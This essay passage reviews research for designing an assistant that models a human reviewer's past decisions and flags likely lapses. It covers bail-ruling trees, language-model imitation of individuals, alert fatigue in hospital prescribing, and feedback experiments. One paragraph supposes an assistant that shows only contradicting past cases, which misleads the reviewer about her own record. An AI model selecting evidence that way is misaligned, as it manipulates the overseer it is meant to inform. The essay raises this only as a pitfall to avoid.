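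A ruling counted as unexplainable if every tree on the magistrate's list predicted it incorrectly. About 18% of the rulings were unexplainable, with rates for individual magistrates ranging from 2% to 33%. An assistant could use the same cautious definition of a departure, flagging a decision only when every good model of the reviewer predicts a different one.

The researchers then read the paperwork for 100 of these rulings and traced every one to a problem with the data. Some forms contained errors. In one case, somebody had ticked several boxes for the type of bond, and the data showed a personal bond although the magistrate had argued against it in the comments. In other cases, the magistrate knew about events outside the county. One defendant, for example, had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. The remaining rulings depended on details that the data didn't include. Two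 men faced the same charge of family assault, for example, but one assault was much more violent.

An assistant would flag the rulings that the trees predicted wrongly. In the sample of these rulings, the researchers found gaps in the records rather than careless magistrates, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find lapses. But reading the rulings was unlikely to reveal a lapse, because a magistrate who overlooks something still writes down a reason, and that reason will usually mention some detail that isn't in the data. The researchers also don't report reading any rulings that the trees predicted correctly, where such gaps may be just as common.

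Manchanda and colleagues removed the unexplainable rulings and fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining cases. These trees matched at least 85% of the rulings for 17 of the 21 magistrates. They did about as well on grants as on refusals, so they weren't just predicting "refuse" every time. The researchers conclude from this that the magistrates generally behave like algorithms.

The figure greatly overstates how well a tree would work as a policy model. Before the removal, the best tree had reached 85% for only four magistrates, and the median was 78%. An assistant can't remove the difficult cases in advance, because it can tell that a ruling doesn't fit only after the magistrate has made it. If we count the removed 18% of rulings as misses, a tree that captures 85% of the rest captures about 70% of the total. The researchers also allowed the new trees to be more complex. And they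 scored the original lists of trees on the same cases they had fitted them to, so accuracy on later cases would probably be even lower.

Using the remaining cases, the researchers also compared pairs of similar ones. Two similar cases had the same outcome 76% of the time if one magistrate decided both, and about 55% of the time if two different magistrates did. The gap is good evidence that each magistrate has a policy of their own, and it supports fitting a separate model to each person. The 76% is harder to interpret. It isn't self-agreement, because similar cases aren't identical. And since refusals are so common, any two rulings drawn at random from the full data would agree about 71% of the time. (The experiment sampled each pair of magistrates equally, whatever their caseloads, so the comparison is only rough.)

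### Language models that imitate one person

Linear models and trees need someone to turn each case into features first. A language model can read the script itself and some of the reviewer's past decisions, then predict what she would do. The simplest method is to put the past decisions in the prompt, either a fixed set or the ones most similar to the new request. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on her decisions.

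*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) comes closest to the running example. It asked people whether an AI agent could use particular pieces of their personal data, then predicted each person's answers from that person's other answers. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) imitated annotators who had judged whether one sentence follows from another. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 Americans using two-hour interviews and survey answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and tested it on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies.

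| Study | Without the person's history | With the history in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* | 66.9% | 85.1% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 47.2% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Park and colleagues | 60.4% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Peng and colleagues | 73.4% | 74.8% | – |

The rows aren't comparable. In the first and third, the model without a history was still given details such as the person's age and education. The last row measures how close the answers were, so even random answers score 62.9%.

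In the permissions study, giving the model a person's answers to between one and four earlier queries raised its accuracy from 66.9% to 77.7%. But 69% of the decisions were to allow access, so always predicting "allow" would have been more accurate than the model without a history. The researchers also used only answers of "always" or "never". They left out one-off permissions and refusals, which made up roughly half of all answers and were probably the cases where people were least sure. For testing, they split the questions into five groups instead of holding back later decisions.

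On the quarter of the decisions where the model was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time. That matters more to an assistant than its average accuracy, because an assistant can stay silent about the rest. (How confident it should be before it interrupts depends on how many false alarms the reviewer will put up with.)

The model that reached 85.1% accuracy also used the decisions of people with similar preferences. With only the person's own history, accuracy was 84.4%. If a company used the first kind of model to gain the extra 0.7 points, its flags would partly compare the reviewer with her colleagues, even though they are supposed to compare her only with her own past.

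The model did worst on people whose answers varied a lot between areas of life, and for one person it was right only 49% of the time. This person mostly shared data about travel, health and the home, and mostly refused to for finance, shopping and social life, which is a sensible policy and could be a consistent one. The model seems to have applied what it learned in one area to another. A flag based on that mistake would have wrongly marked the person as inconsistent.

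Park and colleagues also had participants answer the same questions again two weeks later, and participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Always giving the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, so the simulation's 72.8% covered about two thirds of the distance between that baseline and self-agreement. This is a fairer measure than dividing the simulation's score by self-agreement, which gives 92%, because the most common answer alone gets 75% that way. In games played for real money, the interviews and surveys didn't help. The simulation's average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for people repeating their own choices.

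Peng and colleagues studied people from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset in which people's answers matched their earlier ones with an average accuracy of 81.72% over 17 tasks. An earlier test of simulations built from this dataset had reported 72% accuracy, or 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, but hadn't compared the simulations with simpler models. Peng and colleagues made that comparison and found that predictions from 500 answers were no more accurate than predictions from 14 demographic facts. The full history helped somewhat with telling people apart, but the correlation across people between predicted and actual answers was still low, at 0.20 with the history and 0.15 with demographics alone.

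An assistant has an easier task than these simulations. Most of the 500 questions were about personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, while the new studies asked about things like sharing news articles or applying for jobs. The coding reviewer's log, by contrast, contains thousands of decisions of the same kind the model has to predict. The permissions study had that advantage too, which probably explains much of its better result.

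Chen and colleagues' results suggest how much data a language model needs to learn one person's judgments. They compared prompting a model with 50 of an annotator's past answers to fine-tuning it on hundreds. Fine-tuning worked considerably better with the small models they mainly tested, but the gap was smaller with larger models. They also trained a classifier to tell which of four annotators had written an answer and its explanation. It was right 57% of the time from one example and 96% from the average of fifty. Part of that was writing style, but a person's pattern can be clear across fifty decisions and still be very hard to see in one, so an assistant can know a reviewer well in general and be unsure about a particular request.

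### Describing a policy in words

A language model could use a written description of the reviewer's policy instead of her past decisions. She could read and correct the description. Chen and colleagues tried something similar, using profiles that summarised each annotator's tendencies. With the same model as in the table, the profile alone raised accuracy only from 47.2% to 49.2%, while 50 examples without a profile raised it to 53.5%.

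A long description can also change how a language model applies each part of it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had six language models judge 500 conversations against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each model judged every conversation against all the rules together and against one rule at a time. In one conversation, an AI told a user who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from someone drunker. One model judged that this reply broke the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57.

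Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts when the model saw them one at a time than when it saw the full set, and the models were nearly always more lenient with the full set. The share of conversations where the overall verdict contradicted the separate ones rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of that rise is expected, because 57 separate checks offer many more chances for one stray "yes", but that can't explain the leniency on individual rules. The study doesn't show which verdict was right, and a model may be too strict when it sees a rule by itself.

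Liao and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the contradictions. When the models had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict, contradictions fell in three models and rose in two. Training one model to agree with its own separate verdicts cut its contradiction rate from 71% to 38%. Clearer rules, with explicit priorities and exemptions, also helped.

This study didn't involve imitating a reviewer, so it applies only indirectly to policy models. But if the same thing happens with a written list of fifty habits, the policy model will predict "allow" too often, and the reviewer's careless approvals will match its predictions. Adding a habit to the list could also change the model's predictions for unrelated requests, even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

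A safer design asks the language model one narrow question at a time, such as whether any password in the script opens another system. The company records the answers as features and fits a small tree or linear model to the reviewer's actual decisions. This might reduce accuracy only slightly. In the study by Park and colleagues, a conventional statistical model using demographics and survey answers reached 72.6%, almost the same as the prompted language model, though it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions. But the policy model can't learn from details that nobody thought to ask about.

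## When should the assistant speak up?

The policy model supplies a probability for each decision the reviewer makes, and the assistant has to use it to decide whether to show a flag. The simplest rule is to flag every decision the model didn't predict. If the model matches 80% of her decisions, she would get 40 flags a day, or one every twelve minutes. If she makes eight lapses a day, at least 32 of those flags would be false.

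### Measuring surprise

It makes more sense to start from how improbable her decision was. The surprise score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the decision she actually made:

surprise = −log₂ P(her decision, given the request)

Scores are in bits, and each extra bit means the model gave the decision half the probability. On request 171, the model gave "escalate" a probability of 94% and "allow" 6%, so her "allow" scores 4.1 bits. Escalating would have scored 0.09 bits.

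For the 0-to-10 risk score, the model has to estimate the spread of its errors as well as predict a score. If those errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, her score of 2 is 3.3 standard deviations below the predicted 7. Under a bell curve, surprise grows with the square of the gap, so a five-point gap adds 25 times as much surprise as a one-point gap.

Surprise matters because lapses make up a larger share of improbable decisions. Suppose she allows six out of 100 requests like number 171, four through lapses and two for a good reason that isn't in the log. Each of the six then has a 67% chance of being a lapse. If she allows 50 out of 100 requests of another kind, again with four lapses, the chance is only 8%. As long as the rate of lapses stays the same, each extra bit of surprise doubles the chance that a decision is a lapse.

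The rate will vary in practice, and is probably higher for long scripts. The model's 6% could also be wrong. The company should therefore check the score against what she did after earlier flags. If she took back 12 of the 40 decisions that scored between 4 and 5 bits, the next such decision has roughly a 30% chance of being a lapse.

The score also keeps the assistant quiet on close calls. If the model gives each answer 50%, either one scores just 1 bit. That is useful because people seem to contradict themselves most where their preferences are weak. Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, had 3,510 American academics choose between pairs of journals and other places to publish, about 46 pairs each. The researchers worked out each person's ranking from these choices. Only 3.3% of the choices contradicted the person's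 own ranking, and the contradictions tended to involve places low on the list. Van Buskirk and colleagues infer that people had less settled preferences there. (The 3.3% is a little flattering, since the ranking came from the same choices.)

Flagging a departure is worth little when the choice is nearly a tie, because the overseer gains nothing by switching between answers that are about equally good. Some close calls have high stakes, but for those she would learn more from a colleague than from her own past judgments.

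### The cost of interrupting

Even a probable lapse may not be worth an interruption. The assistant should show a flag when

chance of a lapse × cost of leaving it > cost of interrupting

*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) traces the idea of weighing the value of acting against the disruption of interrupting to a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. For example, if a second look takes the reviewer two minutes and an uncorrected lapse wastes 20 minutes of the company's work on average, a flag saves time on average when the chance of a lapse is above 10%.

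The threshold should depend on how much time a wrong decision would waste. A needless escalation might waste only ten minutes of the security team's time, which raises the break-even point to 20%. Wrongly allowing a script that can open the customer database might waste 100 hours, which lowers it to 0.03%. At that level the assistant would flag almost every such script she allowed, and the company would do better to require a second reviewer for all of them.

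Interruptions are more disruptive at some moments than at others. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which software developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. It also cites a 65-person study in which preference for an assistant that took account of what the programmer was doing was 90%, compared with 47% for a persistent one. If the flag on request 171 appears before the reviewer opens request 172, she still has the script in mind and loses little more than the two minutes. If it appears when she is halfway through request 172, she has to find her place in both requests.

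The burden of receiving advice also differs between people. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that decides when to speak based on how each person weighs that burden against the benefits.

The simple rule assumes that a flag always corrects a lapse and never spoils a sound decision. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Should I stay or should I show?*. They define the value of showing someone a piece of information as the expected fall in that person's error, which is negative if the information tends to mislead. They prove that when a system may show information only so often, the best policy is to show it only in cases where its value is above a threshold. The threshold picks out the cases with the highest value and excludes any with negative value, even if the system then shows information less often than the limit allows.

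A company could limit flags to ten a day, or to 5% of an overseer's decisions. For the 5% limit, it can set the threshold so that it would have flagged 5% of last month's decisions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) applies such budgets to AI agents that ask their users questions, and measures the burden of the questions as well as their number.

A real system has to estimate the value of speaking, and it may estimate badly. Giacchetta and colleagues show that such a system can do worse than one that never speaks, but the possible harm shrinks towards zero as the system speaks less often. This is a good reason to start with few flags.

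### Why most flags are false

Suppose the reviewer makes lapses in 4% of her 200 daily decisions. That is eight lapses and 192 sound decisions. The company is choosing between two thresholds:

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses flagged, out of 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Sound decisions flagged, out of 192 | about 19 (10%) | about 4 (2%) |
| Flags per day | about 25 | about 8 |
| Share of flags that point to a lapse | 24% | about half |

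The last row shows the precision of the flags. At the loose threshold, three out of four flags are false, even though the assistant catches three quarters of the lapses and leaves 90% of the sound decisions alone. This is because sound decisions outnumber lapses by 24 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds about 17 flags a day and catches two more lapses, so only 11% or 12% of the additional flags are right. The loose threshold is worth using only if this figure, rather than the 24% average, exceeds the break-even point. With a break-even point of 10%, it is barely worth using.

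The loose threshold stops being worthwhile if flags sometimes lead the overseer to reverse sound decisions. Suppose she corrects 80% of flagged lapses but also reverses 10% of flagged sound decisions. With the loose threshold, she fixes 4.8 lapses a day and reverses 1.9 sound decisions, a net gain of 2.9. With the strict threshold, she fixes 3.2 and reverses 0.4, a net gain of 2.8. She would be reading three times as many flags under the loose threshold for almost no extra benefit.

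Precision is harder to achieve when lapses are rarer. For half the flags to be right when 4% of decisions are lapses, the assistant must flag lapses at 24 times the rate at which it flags sound decisions. When only 1% are lapses, it must flag them at 99 times that rate, and flags at the table's strict threshold would be right about one time in five. A careful reviewer therefore gets less precise flags than a careless one from an equally good assistant, and precision would fall further if the flags helped her make fewer lapses.

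### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have had this problem on a large scale. Prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them, a problem called alert fatigue. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than anyone's past decisions, so they are indirect evidence about flags based on an overseer's own judgments.

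The usual measure is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives a range of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts in different health systems, with a median of 87%. The same range appears for drug-safety alerts in a 2013 paper, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues' *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*.

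More recent data look similar. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* counted 3.7 million interruptive alerts at one institution in the first half of 2023. Of the 1,500 kinds of alert, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time, and the others 75% of the time. A company could check whether a few kinds of request produce most of the flags its reviewers reject, and fix or silence those flags first.

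An override doesn't prove that the alert was wrong. A doctor may know about an interaction and accept the risk or, more dangerously, may dismiss a warning that deserved attention. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the true ones. The two minutes in the simple rule therefore understate the harm of a false flag, which also makes later flags less effective.

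Showing fewer alerts can help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre that showed its staff an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which a later review judged clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which reduced the number of alerts by 75% and improved acceptance.

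Another option is to interrupt only for the most serious alerts and display the others less prominently. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system with three alert levels. The system stopped 96.9% of the problem prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders. The levels covered different kinds of problem, and a mandatory alert presumably left the doctor little choice, so the figures don't isolate the effect of prominence. Still, only 517 of the 52,146 reminders worked. If the coding company moved its weaker flags into an end-of-day list, the reviewer might never read it.

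### Alerts learned from past practice

Some medical systems are closer in design to the assistant. They learn from records what clinicians usually do for a patient in a given condition, and raise an alert when a clinician does something different. They compare a decision with the practice of many clinicians rather than with the clinician's own past decisions. Studying them can therefore show whether unusual decisions are often mistakes, but not whether people welcome being compared with their own past judgments.

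Hauskrecht and colleagues used the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients from a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. They fitted models to patients from 2002–2004 and tested them on patients from 2005–2006. Each model predicted one action, such as ordering a particular blood test or giving a particular drug, from the patient's condition at eight each morning. The anomaly score was 1 − P, where P is the model's probability for what the clinicians did. This score ranks decisions in the same order as the surprise score, but it separates very unlikely decisions less. A decision with a probability of 1 in 20 scores 0.95 and one with a probability of 1 in 2,000 scores 0.9995, while their surprise scores are 4.3 and 11 bits.

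The system recalculated the score the next morning and used the lower of the two, so an action had to stay unusual to cause an alert. Waiting removes some false alarms, but the coding company could use this method only for actions it can still undo a day later.

Fifteen physicians judged 222 of the alerts, with three physicians assigned to each. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three said it was, and 55% met that standard. The share rose from 25% for the weakest anomalies to 66% for the strongest. One useful alert concerned a patient whose one-week order for a thyroid drug had run out during a longer stay than planned, and nobody had renewed it. Among the alerts judged not useful was a recommendation to continue a blood thinner for a patient who had gone back to surgery because of bleeding, a fact recorded only in the written notes.

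These results are encouraging, since two out of three is far better than the strict threshold in the running example. But the researchers chose the 222 alerts from 4,870 candidates and favoured those with high scores, so a system running all day would probably do worse. The score was also only a modest guide to usefulness. A randomly chosen useful alert scored higher than a randomly chosen useless one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Inconsistent judgments may be part of the problem, because pairs of physicians agreed on only 59% to 80% of the alerts.

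Schiff, Volk and Volodarskaya (2017), in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, tested a similar system on the records of 747,985 outpatients. It produced 15,693 alerts, about one for every 48 patients. Reviewers read 300 of the charts and found a possible medication error in about 75% of them. According to *Better medicine through machine learning*, the 75% refers to alerts that the charts confirmed as valid, and three quarters of those were clinically useful. If so, about 56% of all the alerts were useful, close to the figure from Pittsburgh.

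The same commercial product, MedAware, did slightly better in *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020), where 79.7% of a reviewed sample of its alerts were clinically valid. The hospitals' existing rule-based software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Comparison with past practice can evidently find mistakes that the existing rules don't cover.

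None of these three studies shows what happens when busy clinicians receive the alerts, because the researchers generated them afterwards from old records. The precision figures also don't measure how many errors the systems missed, since a system can reach high precision by flagging only blatant mistakes. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that systems of this type often exceed 75% precision, but that researchers hadn't systematically measured the share of errors caught.

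### Learning when to speak

A designer can train a second model to decide when the assistant should speak, instead of setting a threshold by hand. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* tested such a model in an experiment where advice came only after people had made their own predictions. Each of the 1,096 participants assessed 50 defendants, estimating how likely each defendant was to break the terms of their pretrial release. The researchers had trained the timing model on 6,250 earlier predictions, each labeled by whether the advising algorithm had come closer to the truth than the person.

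The timing model made the right choice, speaking when the algorithm was more accurate than the person and staying silent otherwise, in 74.1% of predictions. Random timing was right in 58.4%. A system that never spoke would have been right in 62.5%, because people in the group with learned timing were at least as accurate as the algorithm that often. The timing model's advantage over this tougher baseline was about 12 points.

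People's final estimates improved too. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.781 with learned timing, 0.770 when they always saw the advice after their own estimate, 0.755 with random timing and 0.719 with no advice. Perfect timing would have given 0.825, so learned timing achieved about a fifth of the possible gain over constant advice.

Participants also followed advice more often when it was rarer. Those who saw advice every time adopted it exactly in 30.5% of the cases where it differed from their own estimate. Those who saw it at random times did so in 68.3%, although random timing didn't pick better moments to give it. Within the random group, people who happened to get less advice followed it more often. The researchers call this a scarcity effect, but note that the experiment doesn't establish what caused the gap between groups.

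A newer experiment suggests that the effect depends on the person. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Participants were told that the second adviser advised selectively, but it withheld advice at random, so the advice it gave was no better. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective adviser's advice, while people who didn't tended to accept less.

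Acceptance also fell over time among the self-described experts, even though all the advice was appropriate, but it fell more slowly with the selective adviser. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the fall to the effort of repeatedly reconciling advice with one's own judgment. An experienced reviewer may therefore tire of flags even when they are good. A new reviewer might think silence means that she has lost the assistant's help or that her decision is approved, so the company should explain that it means only that the decision looks normal for her.

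In two user studies, Giacchetta and colleagues compared a learned policy for showing information with letting participants request it. The policy did better or about as well, depending on the task. Their analysis suggests that people followed the information less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it. A "show me similar past requests" button might therefore be a useful addition to flags, though a reviewer who hasn't noticed a password would have no reason to press it.

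All of this learning requires feedback. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that starts with no record of a person and learns which kind of help suits them for each kind of question. It worked with 80 real users, but it learned from whether each answer was correct. The coding company seldom finds out whether a decision was correct. It can record only whether the reviewer kept or changed her decision after a flag, and she may change a sound decision just because the assistant questioned it.

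The company gets no feedback on decisions the assistant doesn't flag. It could ask the overseer to review a small random sample of them, mixed in with flagged decisions and unlabeled. If she reverses 3 of 100 unflagged decisions, the assistant is missing about six lapses a day, however precise its flags are.

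## Do people decide better when inconsistencies are pointed out?

A flag is useful only if the person who reads it then decides better. The research on bootstrapping and hospital alerts doesn't show whether this happens. Other experiments have come closer to testing it by showing people a conflict in their judgments, a summary of how they decide, or similar past cases. Each of these differs from the assistant's flags in some important way, so the evidence is indirect.

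### Pricing apartments twice

The closest experiment is *(De)Noise*. Its 643 participants estimated the prices of 30 apartments and then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways:

- One group went through the estimates one at a time, without help.
- Another saw the apartments again in random pairs.
- A third saw pairs that an algorithm had chosen because the participant's estimates conflicted with the majority's view.
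- A fourth saw pairs chosen in the same way, with a statement that the estimates were inconsistent.
- The last group went through the estimates one at a time and saw a machine's price estimate for each apartment.

The chosen pairs are the closest thing to a flag. If a participant priced apartment A at $900,000 and apartment B at $700,000, but most people thought B was worth more, the algorithm would show A and B together again without suggesting a price for either. The participant would then have to decide whether to lower A's price, raise B's or leave both unchanged.

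People changed 29% of their estimates when they reviewed them one by one, 39% with chosen pairs, and 67% with machine advice. Accuracy improved by $33,132 with chosen pairs and by $104,863 with advice. Both aids also brought different people's estimates closer together, and advice did so more than pairs.

Pointing out conflicts helped about a third as much as giving people an answer. But the advice had a big advantage because the model behind it had learned from true prices, while the algorithm that chose the pairs needed only people's estimates. Without true answers to learn from, the coding company could build a similar tool for pointing out conflicts but would struggle to build the advice model.

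Telling participants that a pair was inconsistent had no significant additional effect. Presumably most of them could see the problem once the two apartments were side by side. If the same is true of coding requests, the four old cases under the flag matter more than the flag's wording. But apartments are easier to compare than scripts, and the reviewer might not notice what four scripts have in common unless the assistant points to the password.

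The experiment probably overstates how much a reviewer could gain from comparison with her own past judgments. The choice of pairs drew on the majority's view, which can expose a bias that a person's own past estimates would share. Agreement between people also rose, as we should expect when an aid steers everyone towards the majority. An assistant that compares each reviewer with her own record could remove the disagreement due to occasion noise, but might not reduce the lasting differences between reviewers.

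The participants were also lay people doing a single session. They had no long-standing policy to return to, and in the lens-model studies novices gained more from consistency than experts did. One session is too short to show whether people get tired of an aid or learn to ignore it.

### How much does a second look do by itself?

The participants behind the 29% figure changed their estimates without any aid. People also reverse simple choices. In *Menu Design Meets Market Design* (Caspari, Hild and colleagues, 2026), participants made fifteen choices between bundles of tasks, with an incentive to pick the bundle they preferred. Afterwards, they unexpectedly got to reconsider each choice against an alternative they had rejected, and they reversed about one choice in six.

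All of these choices count as lapses, but someone nearly indifferent between two bundles can switch and be no better off. Almost one choice in five was a clearer mistake because it involved an objectively dominated bundle, meaning another bundle on offer was better whatever the participant's tastes.

The coding company therefore needs a baseline before it can say that flags work. Suppose the reviewer takes back 12 of 40 flagged decisions, or 30%. If she would also take back 30% of decisions picked at random, the policy model adds nothing, and the company could have her recheck random decisions instead. If she would take back only 5% of the random ones, the model is finding decisions that need another look. The company can get this baseline from the random sample of unflagged decisions it already uses to look for missed lapses, provided she can't tell which decisions the model picked.

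Some of Caspari and colleagues' participants chose from a large menu, and others made a series of choices between two bundles. Breaking the problem into pairs didn't help. Among low-ability participants, it led to more reversals and greater confidence. The experiment tested making choices rather than reviewing them, but it suggests that presenting options in pairs doesn't help by itself. In the apartment experiment, which apartments the algorithm paired probably mattered more than the use of pairs.

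Reversals in real life are harder to interpret. Caspari and colleagues cite data from New York City's high-school admissions, where about 7% of families reapply after learning their assignment. More than 70% of these families reverse a ranking they submitted months earlier. Some may have made a poor first choice. Others may have visited the school since then, and it would be unfair to flag them as inconsistent.

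### Showing people their own weights

Yu and Kuncel suggested that judges might become more consistent if they saw their own fitted weights. Psychologists had tested this idea decades earlier as part of what they called cognitive feedback. Ordinary outcome feedback gives people the right answer after each case, whereas cognitive feedback describes the relationships between the features, the truth and the person's judgments. In 1971 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond proposed showing people these relationships with computer graphics.

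Cognitive feedback has three components, which correspond roughly to parts of the lens model equation:

- Task information describes how the features relate to the truth, including the best weights and how well they predict it (Re).
- Cognitive information describes the person's own policy, such as the weights she uses and how consistently she applies them (Rs).
- Functional validity information describes how well the person's judgments and policy match the truth (r and G).

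An assistant that knows only the reviewer's past decisions can offer only cognitive information, which seems to be the least useful kind. A 1989 review by William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor suggested that improvements in people's performance came from task information. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues then tested this in an experiment with 133 students, reported in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (1992).

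The students predicted how many games major league baseball teams would win. A week later, they received one of four combinations of feedback, or none, and made predictions again. Students who received task information did better than those who received no feedback. Students who saw only their own policy did no better than those who received no feedback, and adding their policy to task information didn't help either.

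Each group had only about 27 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The students may also have had a poor policy, in which case following it more closely would help them little. An experienced reviewer should have more to gain from sticking to her policy, although the lens-model studies suggest she already follows it fairly well.

A more important difference is that a summary of someone's weights doesn't show them where they went wrong. The coding reviewer could look at a chart showing that passwords account for a quarter of her risk score and still miss the password on line 40. She already knew that passwords mattered. A flag would show her that this particular request needs another look. The results from Balzer and colleagues are therefore good evidence that giving reviewers a chart of their weights won't improve their decisions, but only weak evidence against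 flags.

The students rated all the kinds of feedback about equally understandable and helpful, although only some kinds improved their predictions. A company that asks its reviewers whether they find flags helpful may therefore learn very little about whether the flags improve their decisions.

Feedback can also make people perform worse. Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996) pooled 607 effects based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to put a typical person with feedback ahead of about 66% of people without it. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance, and sampling error couldn't explain this.

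Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback becomes less effective as it shifts attention from the task to the self. Flags may have this problem, because "you don't usually do this" is a statement about the reviewer. Instead of rereading the script, she might wonder whether her manager thinks she is careless. Listing the old requests gives her information about the task. "Four similar requests used a password that also opened the customer database" would probably work better than "your decision is inconsistent", even if both messages came from the same prediction.

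Examining one's own reasoning also takes effort. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, tested an AI system that criticised people's reasoning instead of giving them an answer. This could reduce over-reliance on AI, but it increased users' mental load. The coding reviewer may not have time for much help of this kind.

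### Showing people similar past cases

The assistant listed four old requests under the flag on request 171. People already use past cases in much the same way without software. Hoch and Schkade (1996), in *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems*, studied forecasting and found that people often search memory for a similar situation, then adjust slightly from what happened there. They predicted from a theoretical model that this would work reasonably well when outcomes are highly predictable and quite poorly when they aren't, and their experiment confirmed both predictions.

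Suppose a grocer wants to forecast the sales from a promotion. Sales depend partly on known features, such as the discount, and partly on luck. If the grocer copies the result of one earlier promotion with exactly the same features, the forecast includes that promotion's luck, which won't repeat. The new promotion adds its own luck, so luck counts twice in the error. Averaging four matching promotions reduces the old luck to a quarter, and a formula fitted to hundreds of promotions removes nearly all of it.

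The table gives the average squared error of each method, where always guessing the overall average would score 1:

| Share of the variation that the features explain | One matching case | Average of four matching cases | Formula fitted to many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 1.40 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

With 30% predictability, copying one perfectly matched case is worse than ignoring the features. Real matches are never perfect, so the figures for past cases overstate how well the method works.

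An old ruling is also affected by occasion noise, the chance variation in how the same person judges the same request at different times. If the correlation between the reviewer's first and second scores is 0.64 and the standard deviation of her scores is 2.5 points, a single old score is typically about 1.5 points away from what she would usually give that request. For the average of four old scores, the gap is typically within about 0.75 points. Four old requests are therefore much better evidence of her usual standard than one, provided they resemble the new request in the ways that matter to her.

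How the assistant picks which past decisions to show also matters. Suppose an overseer allows a request, but of the 20 most similar past requests she escalated 12 and allowed eight. An assistant that looks only for past decisions that contradict the new one can easily find four escalations to show her, and she will think she always escalates such requests. It would be more honest to show her the four most similar requests, whatever she decided, or to add that she escalated 12 of the 20.

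Hoch and Schkade also found that people made significantly better forecasts when given a simple linear model together with a computerised database of past cases. This is encouraging because the assistant also combines a policy model with a list of old requests. But the forecasters could use their model's answer directly, and that model predicted what would happen rather than what they would normally say. The improvement may therefore have come more from the model's good forecasts than from any check on consistency.

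### Revising the standard instead of the decision

A person shown a conflict sometimes decides that their judgment is right and their description of their standard is wrong. Zhang and Davis (2026), in *Interactive Explainable Ranking*, built a tool for this situation. The user ranks a set of items and writes down criteria, with a weight for each. Older tools of this kind force the ranking to follow from the criteria. This one lets the user edit the ranking, criteria and weights separately, and shows where they conflict.

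Suppose a film festival judge gives equal weight to story and camera work. Film A scores 8 for story and 4 for camera work, averaging 6, and film B scores 6 and 7, averaging 6.5. Yet the judge ranked A above B. If the ranking was a mistake, the judge can move B above A. If the judge cares more about story than the equal weights implied, they can give it more than 60% of the weight, which puts A ahead. They can also add a missing criterion, such as originality, on which A is much stronger.

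The coding reviewer faces a similar choice when she sees a flag, but in the design described so far, she can only change her decision or keep it. If she could also mark a flag as "the model has my standard wrong" or "there is information missing", the company would know whether to refit the model or add a feature. It would also have better data for deciding when to show later flags. (She might start using these buttons to dismiss flags quickly, so somebody should check a few of her answers.)

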